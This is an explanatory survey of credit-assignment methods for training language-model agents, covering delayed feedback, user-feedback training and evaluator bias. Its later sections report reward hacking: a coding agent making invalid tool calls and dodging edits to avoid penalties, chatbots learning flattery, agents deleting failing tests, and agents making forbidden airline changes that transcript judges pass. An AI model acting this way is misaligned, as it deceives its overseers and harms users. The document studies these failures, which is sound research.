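To estimate the chances of success, GraphHCA merges all the runs of a task into one graph, with situations as points and actions as arrows. Successful endings have the value 1 and failed endings 0. The value of any other situation is the average of the values it leads to, weighted by how often the agent took each action and slightly discounted so that detours lower the value. A small minimum value keeps the logarithms finite. GraphHCA repeats the calculation until the values settle, then standardizes the credits of actions that leave the same situation.

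In the coding agent's four runs, the situation before step 3 has a value of about 0.5, because two of the four runs succeeded. Opening the wrong file leads to a situation with a value of 0, and every later situation also has a value of 0. GraphHCA's step correction therefore applies only to step 3. The two opening steps get no correction because they were the same in every run, whereas GiGPO would have given them credit in accepted runs and blame in rejected ones. But GraphHCA adds its correction to the GRPO score, so the 37 competent steps still end up with −1.

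On ALFWorld, GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points and the best competing step-level method by up to 4.7. It also avoids HCAPO's extra pass through the language model, which made HCAPO the slowest of the compared methods at calculating credit. Its assumptions suit ALFWorld better than real software work, where the same code may pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### Trusting step credit only where it is reliable

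Step-level comparisons often rest on a handful of runs, and the agent's later actions can affect the result more than the action being compared. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how badly these comparisons can fail.

A shopping agent had to buy meat snacks in a particular flavor. In two successful runs, it clicked on the correct flavor from the same page. One run finished in 8 steps, and the other went through more search results and took 23. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of 3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run. In a second example, the task was to put a cooled pot on a stove, and the agent washed the pot in four runs. Washing doesn't cool a pot, but one of the runs succeeded because of later actions, and the washing in that run got an advantage of 4.13.

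AdaStep reduces the step correction in situations where it is unreliable. The best weight is roughly

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{variance in returns due to the choice of action}}{\text{total variance in returns}}.$$

If the returns from a situation have a variance of 0.25, and differences between actions account for only 0.05 of it, the correction gets a weight of about one fifth. The program estimates this weight from returns GiGPO has already calculated, so no new runs are needed.

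With this weighting, choosing the correct flavor got positive credit in both runs, 1.07 in the short one and 0.35 in the long one. Credit for washing the pot dropped from 4.13 to 0.86. That is still too much for a useless action, because the run succeeded and AdaStep keeps the shared score. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 9.36 percentage points over GiGPO across three language models and three benchmarks.

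*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the weight differently. Its method, GACA, measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, on average per token, and divides by the average for the run. The result *c* is above 1 for an unusually surprising response. GACA then mixes the two kinds of credit:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{run}} + \lambda_t A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1).$$

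An average response gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and one at least twice as surprising as average gets all of it. The reasoning is that the agent tends to be unsure where it has several real options, and the choice between them may matter. Surprising wording isn't the same as an important decision, however, so the paper tested whether the weights were reaching the right steps. These are the success rates of the smaller Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld:

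| How GACA's two kinds of credit were mixed | Success |
|---|---|
| Run-level credit only | 85.94% |
| Step-level credit only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.05% |
| Weights based on surprise | 96.88% |
| The same surprise scores, shuffled among the steps of each run | 88.54% |

Step credit alone did slightly worse than the shared score it was meant to improve on. Most of the gain came from combining the two. The shuffled scores did worse than a fixed mixture, which is good evidence that surprise carries some information about where step credit helps. But each model was trained only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

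Comparisons between papers are less informative than these internal tests. The next table shows the GACA paper's success rates for GRPO, GiGPO and GACA, along with HCAPO's results.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, original results | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
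| GiGPO, later results with updated software | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| HCAPO | – | 91.4% | – | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

GiGPO's later ALFWorld score with the smaller model was almost 7 points higher than its original score, although its rule for assigning credit was the same. (In the later WebShop results, the agent also had 30 steps instead of 15.) A difference of a few points between two papers could therefore come from the software or the training settings instead of the credit method.

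### Having the agent cite the steps that mattered

GiGPO and GraphHCA need situations to recur, which is rare when an agent searches the web and its record keeps growing. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., October 2026) matches similar actions instead. Its agent periodically summarizes its work to save space and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the program checks the citations against other runs of the same task. It treats two searches as the same if they found mostly the same documents. A cited turn in a successful run normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite a matching turn, but it gets no extra credit if any failed run cites one. In a failed run, a cited turn gets extra blame if at least two failed runs and no successful runs cite a matching turn. Uncited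 turns keep the ordinary GRPO score.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Yin and colleagues also report gains of 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two other research benchmarks. An important part of the improvement came from assigning more blame to searches that recurred in failed runs.

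For the coding agent, this could work well if both rejected runs cited the wrong file as important evidence and neither accepted run did. But if the agent never identified its choice of file as important, it might not cite step 3.

### Trying another action from the same state

All of these methods infer a step's effect from past runs. A more direct test is to return to the point before the step and try a different action. Zhang's survey proves when this works.

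Suppose someone saves the exact state before step 3. In one branch, the agent opens the wrong file, and in the other it opens the right one. Both branches then continue under the same policy, with the same time limit and the same standard for acceptance. The effect of the step is

$$\Delta = E\big[R(\text{wrong file}) - R(\text{right file}) \mid \text{same restored state}\big],$$

and the average difference over many pairs of branches is an unbiased estimate of it. With chances of acceptance of 5% and 95%, the expected results are −0.9 and +0.9, so Δ is −1.8. The advantage of the same mistake was only −1.4, because it compares the mistake with the agent's usual behavior, which includes making that mistake 22% of the time.

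Exact restoration is difficult. Copying the conversation back into the model may not restore the model's internal state, and it doesn't restore changed files, a database or a website. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to see how much their results differ. The test also requires many verdicts. With ten pairs of branches for each of the coding agent's 40 steps, a person would have to judge 800 results, which would take 200 hours at 15 minutes each.

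A text log is much cheaper, but Zhang proves that it may not even settle whether an action helped or hurt. Imagine a hidden coin flip that determines which of two actions the agent takes. The log shows the same text every time, followed by action 1 or action 0, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Hidden coin | Action taken | Logged result | Other action's result in world A | Other action's result in world B |
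|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Success | Failure | Success |
| Tails | 0 | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds only on tails, so action 1 is better by 0.5. In world B, action 0 always succeeds and action 1 succeeds only on heads, so action 1 is worse by 0.5. We can't tell from the log which world we are in, however many runs it contains.

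The example works because the action depends on something that affects the result but isn't in the log. If the agent instead picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the logged text, the coin can't influence the choice. In world A, some runs would then take action 0 on heads and fail, and with enough runs we could tell from the log which action is better. Ordinary training is often close to this case, as long as the comparison uses everything the agent saw.

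Matching situations across runs can break that condition. GACA's paper acknowledges that GiGPO-style grouping matches steps by their current observation, so it may combine steps with different histories. Suppose two runs reach the same file, but only one has read the fault report carefully. That run is more likely both to make the right edit and to do well afterwards, so the comparison would credit the edit for the careful reading. Hindsight scores have a similar weakness because, as Zhang points out, knowing that a run succeeded doesn't show whether an action caused the success or was merely followed by good luck.

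### Automatic verdicts and short tasks

Human contractors compared the clips in 2017, but the benchmark results for GRPO and its repairs involve no human reviewers. ALFWorld and WebShop check automatically whether the agent completed the task. In Self-Credit's experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, a language model compared the agent's answer with a known correct one. Zhang describes credit assignment for subjective or uncertain verdicts as "largely unsolved".

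The tasks are also short. ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps and WebShop 15 or 30, depending on the study. According to Zhang's survey of work up to July 2026, researchers had tested these methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, although software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. With hundreds of steps, an identical situation is less likely to recur late in a run, and a small error in each step's credit has more chances to matter.

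Zhang also checked how 42 of the papers reported their experiments. Forty included a comparison with a method that scores whole runs. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget, only 10 repeated the training, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

Using human verdicts in the same way would take a lot of reviewing time. GACA's smaller ALFWorld model trained on 16 tasks at a time, with eight runs of each, for 300 updates. That makes 38,400 verdicts, which would take people 9,600 hours at 15 minutes each.

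Reviewers also make mistakes, which affect both the shared score and the corrections for individual steps because both use the same verdicts. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects one of the coding agent's two good runs. GRPO gives the remaining accepted run +1.73 and the other three −0.58, so all 40 steps of the wrongly rejected run count as slightly bad. On average, opening the right file still scores 0.58 and opening the wrong one −0.58, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 1.15. If only one run had been good and the reviewer had rejected it, all four runs would have the same verdict and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

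## Judgments that arrive hours or weeks after the task

Most of the methods described so far use verdicts on the current agent or a very recent version of it. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts the coding agent's repair, and a customer complains three weeks later that an invoice is wrong. By then the agent has worked on hundreds of other tasks, and its developer has updated the policy many times. Several of those tasks may have changed the billing code, so the complaint could be about any of them.

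### Late rewards with labels

The clearest results on late feedback come from bandit problems, named after slot machines. A learner chooses repeatedly among *K* actions, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1. One choice doesn't change what the next one will earn, so there is no chain of steps to untangle. Researchers measure performance by regret, which here means the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. (This is a different quantity from the regret of a video clip.)

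Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, assumed that every late reward is labeled with the choice that earned it. One of their algorithms keeps a queue of unused rewards for each action. An ordinary bandit algorithm runs inside it and requests one action at a time. If that action's queue contains a reward, the inner algorithm gets it at once. If the queue is empty, the program actually takes the action and repeats it until one of its rewards arrives.

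The inner algorithm therefore never experiences a delay. This works because the order of the rewards doesn't matter, as long as each action's rewards keep coming from the same distribution. The only extra cost comes from the choices the program makes while rewards are outstanding:

$$E[\text{regret}] \le E[\text{regret without delay}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, E[G_i].$$

Here Δ*ᵢ* is how much lower the average reward of action *i* is than that of the best action, and *G*ᵢ is the largest number of action *i*'s rewards outstanding at any one time. If the delays have an upper limit, so does the added loss, however long learning continues.

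Old rewards are less useful when payoffs can change over time in any pattern, which researchers call the adversarial case. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the ordinary algorithm, each of which waits for its own reward before choosing again. With a constant delay of 100 rounds, there are 101 copies, and each learns from about 1% of the rounds. In their bounds, delay multiplies the regret in the adversarial case but only adds to it when payoffs are stable.

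### Late rewards without labels

*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) removes the labels that link each reward to an action. At the end of each round, the learner receives only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round. A company that has run several adverts has much the same problem when its sales go up, because it can't tell which adverts were responsible.

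The algorithm takes one action many times in a row. If this lasts much longer than the average delay, most of the rewards that arrive will come from that action. The algorithm does this for each action, compares their average rewards, drops the actions that are clearly worse and repeats with the rest.

With stable payoffs, the resulting regret is of the same order as with labels, provided that the learner knows the average delay and the delays aren't too extreme. Regret is still higher without the labels. In simulations with two actions that succeeded 50% and 60% of the time, it settled at a constant multiple of the regret of Joulani and colleagues' algorithm, and Pike-Burke and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worse.

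Labels matter much more when payoffs can change arbitrarily. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues studied this case in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) and also let the effect of one action spread over several rounds. They proved that no algorithm can do substantially better than theirs.

Suppose a learner makes *T* = 100,000 choices among *K* = 10 actions, and every reward arrives *d* = 100 rounds late. The table gives the regret bounds without their constants and logarithms, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

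| Payoffs | No delay | Late, with labels | Late, summed and without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | √(*KT*) = 1,000 | √(*KT*) + *Kd* = 2,000 | √(*KT*) + *Kd* = 2,000 |
| Can change arbitrarily | √(*KT*) = 1,000 | √((*d*+*K*)*T*) = 3,317 | √((*d*+1)*KT*) = 10,050 |

With 10 million choices and stable payoffs, the delay would add only 10% to the regret. In the bottom row, regret would still be about 3.3 times its no-delay level with labels and about 10 times that level without labels.

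A coding agent can't repeat step 3 of one task a thousand times to see what happens, but its developer could keep one version in service long enough for most incoming complaints to be about that version. It would be easier to record which run produced each change to the code. The developer might then trace a complaint about an invoice to a line of code, and from there to a run, but would still have to work out which of the run's 40 steps caused the problem.

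### Verdicts on an agent that has changed

Even when a complaint is correctly labelled, the agent may have changed by the time it arrives. For example, updates since the faulty repair might have cut the agent's chance of opening the wrong file from 22% to 2%. The complaint is still justified, but training on it at full strength would put effort into correcting a mistake the agent now rarely makes.

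The standard correction is to weight the old judgment by the importance ratio, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Deep COACH applies this ratio to single actions. For opening the wrong file, the ratio is 2/22, or about 0.09, so the old judgment counts for about a tenth as much.

The steps after the mistake need a correction too. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an exact correction for a language model must include the ratio for everything before the action. Once the wrong file is open, the agent may be just as likely to take step 20 as it used to be, which would make step 20's own ratio 1. But the agent now reaches that situation only about a tenth as often.

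For a whole run of *n* actions, the ratio is a product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This weighting gives the right answer on average but becomes extremely noisy in long runs, because small changes multiply. If each of the coding agent's 40 steps has become 10% more likely, the run gets a weight of about 45, compared with about 0.015 if each has become 10% less likely. The noise is worse for language models because they calculate a probability for each token. Over 10,000 tokens, an increase of only 0.1% per token gives a weight of about 22,000, and a decrease of the same size gives about 0.00005.

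A few runs can then dominate an update. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If seven runs each have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 45, the effective sample size is about 1.3. At 15 minutes per verdict, a reviewer would spend two hours judging all eight, but training would get only about as much information as 20 minutes of equally weighted verdicts would provide.

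In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers from versions up to 10 updates old. They capped the ratios at 8, but the effective sample size still collapsed and the model's accuracy dropped sharply. To address this, they made smaller updates when the effective sample size was low and adjusted the baseline, which is subtracted from rewards to reduce noise. Training then remained stable with data up to 128 updates old, though these tests used automatically scored tasks, where new data is easy to get. Smaller updates limit the damage from old verdicts but can't restore the information lost.

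*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that an old sample's useful contribution falls exponentially as the current policy diverges from the one that produced the sample. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that common training setups don't need the importance ratio, which corrects for this difference, because their stability comes from clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy. Those setups generally use data from a very recent policy, so the finding may not apply to a complaint from three weeks ago. Reweighting old samples also can't provide judgments of actions the old agent never took.

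Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, avoids most of the problem by updating its models quickly. For Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). The cycle takes about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Nearly all the training data therefore comes from the version being updated. With a five-hour cycle, a complaint made three weeks after the task could arrive about 100 versions late.

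### The case for waiting

A fast cycle depends on early reactions, but people often can't tell right away whether they have received good help. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has 8K resolution and find out only after buying it that it doesn't. Training on the shopper's first impression would therefore reward the false claim.

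In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the evaluator sees a likely outcome before making a judgment. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer decides whether to buy, and a separate simulation then reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement. After seeing this result, the evaluator compares the chatbot's service with that of another chatbot.

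The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve it by making the product sound better. This independence matters more than perfect accuracy. An evaluator who instead has to imagine the outcome may rely on the chatbot's own claims.

During training, a large language model played both the customer and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. They scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. In the shopping task, training on immediate judgments raised satisfaction ratings but the true benefit fell below zero, while training on judgments made after the outcome raised both.

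Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots, with half assigned to each training method. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after the outcome |
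|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant.

This is good evidence that seeing the outcome leads to better training, at least for simple purchases. It is less direct evidence about human evaluators, because people tested the finished chatbots but didn't provide the judgments that trained them. Each task also had one decision and one easily checked requirement. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations.

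Simulating outcomes also avoids stale verdicts, because nobody has to wait for the real outcomes. For the coding agent, a simulation could run several weeks of invoices through the repaired program before the reviewer decides. The reviewer would then be more likely to reject the faulty repair, but the verdict would still cover all 40 steps.

### Learning from what users do next

People who use a deployed agent rarely fill in an evaluation form, but they accept its suggestions, undo its work and complain. Cursor's Tab model has the simplest version of this feedback because each acceptance or rejection concerns one suggestion. In the simplified example its developers give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

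$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer does longer tasks, and users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In a comparison run on live users, training on these responses increased how often the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they divide credit for a response among the steps that led to it.

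Composer's developers describe two ways in which the agent exploited its reward. They originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

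*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the opposite problem with clarifying questions in Meta's chatbots. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favored long answers over questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying goodbye, so the model learned to favor flattery. After a failed experiment, Meta stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives similar examples, in which more effusive replies had a higher predicted chance of a "love" reaction.

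Some developers use later signals to evaluate a model rather than to train it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) measures how much accepted code remains at two later times. In one comparison, users dismissed about 10% fewer of the new model's suggestions, but the estimates for accepted and retained code were slightly lower at both times. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it isn't clear whether the early and late measures really disagreed.

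Deployed agents also get only one verdict on each task, whereas GRPO needs several attempts to compare. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that training on a single judged attempt can miss better approaches. They analyze when it helps to generate more attempts and have the model score them, which depends on how often its scores are wrong.

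### Which turn a complaint concerns

Corrections from users are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified 26.51% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as new attempts at a request that included feedback. In agent sessions with several user turns, *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out errors 38.7% of the time.

The simplest way to credit such a message is to assume that it concerns the agent's previous turn. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives every conversation an identifier so the server can match each reply to the turn before it, even with many users at once. A separate language model reads the turn and the reply several times and votes +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the model turns it into a short hint. The system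 then compares the agent's token probabilities with and without the hint to find which parts of its response should change. In tests with simulated users, the agent adapted to their preferences in about 10 sessions.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the separate judge. They show the model the user's next message *o* and recalculate the probability of each token *yᵢ* in its earlier reply to the conversation *x*. The token's credit is

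$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The unnecessary words should become less likely when the model is given the complaint, so they get negative credit, while the "yes" can keep its credit. HCAPO uses a similar comparison, but with a successful outcome instead of the user's message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of instruction following. A smaller model gained more on the helpfulness test but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. Other companies' models or older systems had generated the replies in the conversations, and their token probabilities weren't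 available, so the researchers couldn't calculate importance ratios and accepted a biased approximation.

Agents often do a lot of work between user messages. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits each user message to the whole segment since the previous one, including every tool call. In its experiments with simulated users, this helped only when the users' reactions contained useful information about that segment. Segments can also be long. Multi-turn sessions in *PersonaForge* averaged 99.3 tool calls.

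An edit is more precise because it shows which words or lines the user wanted to change. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to learn from edits, such as copying the edited version or treating it as preferable to the original. No single method was always best, and a combination of them worked best in the two areas tested. But the edited line may only be where the mistake became visible.

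*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) illustrates this with a flight booking. The user asks for a departure "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant keeps only flights that leave before 6 p.m. It may then ask several sensible questions about price and airline before proposing a flight. When the user rejects the proposal, a method that blames the latest turn penalizes the choice of flight, even though no flight still on the list could have been right. The rejection doesn't identify the misunderstanding, so the assistant has to work out which earlier turn was at fault. *SIRCA* (2026) notes that there has been little systematic research on using such complaints to find the original mistake.

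## What training rewards when only the result is judged

A rejection shows that something in a run went wrong, but a reviewer can also accept a run that contains mistakes. An agent trained on acceptances can therefore learn habits that its reviewer would never have approved.

### Harmful steps in accepted runs

Suppose the coding agent opens the right file at step 3 and deletes a test that keeps failing at step 20. The remaining tests pass, and the reviewer accepts the repair. GRPO gives every step the same credit, so deleting the test is rewarded as much as finding the file.

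*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) states the problem as a theorem. If the only reward *R* is for the final answer of a run with *T* steps, each step in effect receives *R*/*T*, whether right or wrong. Training therefore strengthens the wrong steps in a successful run along with the right ones. Over many runs, though, undeserved credit and blame average out, leaving the step's effect on the verdict to determine what training reinforces.

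For this reason, training tends to discourage guessing, even though some guesses succeed. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 570 safety tests for agents that use tools, gives the example of a user who wants theater tickets bought with "the card we used last time". The agent finds three saved cards and should ask which one the user means. If it guesses correctly, the result looks perfect. But a random guess is right only one time in three, so training will come to favor asking, as long as users notice when the agent uses the wrong card.

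When only the result is judged, training reinforces deleting a failing test if the deletion makes the reviewer more likely to accept the result. Suppose the agent deletes the test in one run out of five, and the reviewer accepts 80% of those runs but only 50% of the others. With +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the expected reward is +0.6 with the deletion and 0 without it, and the average over all runs is 0.12. Deleting the test therefore has an advantage of +0.48, and leaving it in place has an advantage of −0.12. Collecting more runs doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimates of these advantages more precise.

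Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, measured how often agents break rules that have no effect on the result. They trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to do the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. For other agents, a program also checked each action, penalizing any that broke a rule and giving a small credit to any that met a requirement. These agents almost never broke the rules and still completed most tasks.

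Li and Shi repeated the comparison on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer. The outcome-only agents averaged 3.71 violations per episode, such as destructive file deletions, and the agents with penalties averaged 0.66. The model was small and solved only about one task in ten under either method, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. Both sets of agents were trained, so the comparison also can't show whether outcome rewards added violations or only failed to remove them.

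Penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, since doing nothing breaks no rules. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalties, task success fell to zero in every training run. Their full method also needed a few scripted examples of good behavior at the start, and it covers only violations that a program can recognize, such as deleting a test file. Choosing the wrong file at step 3 is harder to detect.

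### How often a good result hides a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted violations in successful runs of τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy and is scored mainly on whether it reaches the correct final result. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full record of each run and check six things, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and did what it told the customer it had done.

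| Agent | Shop: success | Shop: success without a violation | Airline: success | Airline: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation. In the shop, Mistral's model ranked above Kimi's when only results counted, but below it once violations were included. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94%, so false alarms explain little of these rates. But the count treats misquoting a rule to a customer the same as carrying out a forbidden refund, so the figures are not rates of serious harm or deliberate cheating. The three models also date from 2025.

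A judge who reads the conversation may miss violations that a check of the final state would catch. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The run fails a comparison with the correct final database because the booking is gone, but a language model that reads the transcript passes it.

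Im ran 2,160 such episodes on a newer version of the benchmark. The language-model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of episodes, so testing the judge only for consistency would not have revealed the problem. Without added safeguards, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of episodes, nearly all of them in the airline tasks. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample, and the judge had passed at least 10 of them. A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes.

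The database check has the opposite weakness. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who studied the same airline tasks and found that 8% to 17% of the agent's database changes broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

A judge can only catch faults that show up in what it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that was given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged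 none of the 100 clean runs. This step-checking judge did poorly on faults in the reply itself. When Mohammadi added four different invented promises to the agent's replies, it always caught one of them but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

### Judging a decision after seeing how it turned out

A reviewer who examines both the result and the conduct should do better, but people find it hard to judge the two separately. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version of the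 case while the man died in the other.

The students knew the risk, and the decision was identical in both versions, but they still rated the decision higher when the man lived. Across all the matched cases, good results raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The successful version got the higher rating in 44% of pairs, and the unsuccessful version did in 9%. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version, since many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

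Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 other people about gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

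Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). FORRT, an open-science group that keeps a list of replications, records this as the only replication and as a success in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

| Who decided on heart surgery | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
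|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Telling people to ignore the result may not be enough. In 1988, seven of the eight students asked agreed that results shouldn't count but showed the bias anyway. Most people in the replication thought that results should count, but the 44 who disagreed still gave higher average ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

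Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. In the RLHS study, for instance, seeing the outcome helped evaluators because it revealed facts that customers couldn't check. Outcome bias appears when the evaluator already has all the relevant facts and the result adds only information about luck.

A reviewer with the coding agent's complete log is often in that position. Suppose the fault report makes one file 80% likely to contain the fault, the agent opens that file at step 3, and the fault turns out to be in another. Opening the likelier file was the right decision, but a reviewer who rejects the work and then labels the steps will probably label step 3 too harshly. Step labels are valuable because they add information that the verdict lacks, and outcome bias makes them partly repeat the verdict.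 Collecting the labels before the reviewer learns the result would be sensible, although neither experiment included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result.

The closest test on AI judges of agents concerns a different bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could use tools to check an agent's work. Before a judge began, it saw a false note about the work from a supposed authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge went on to collect decisive evidence against it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it. The experiment doesn't measure outcome bias, because the note was a false opinion and not a true result, but it gives developers a reason to test for that bias before they let an AI judge see the final verdict and label the steps.

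### Work that looks finished

The reviewer can also misjudge the result itself. Training then rewards whatever gets the reviewer's approval, whether or not the work is correct.

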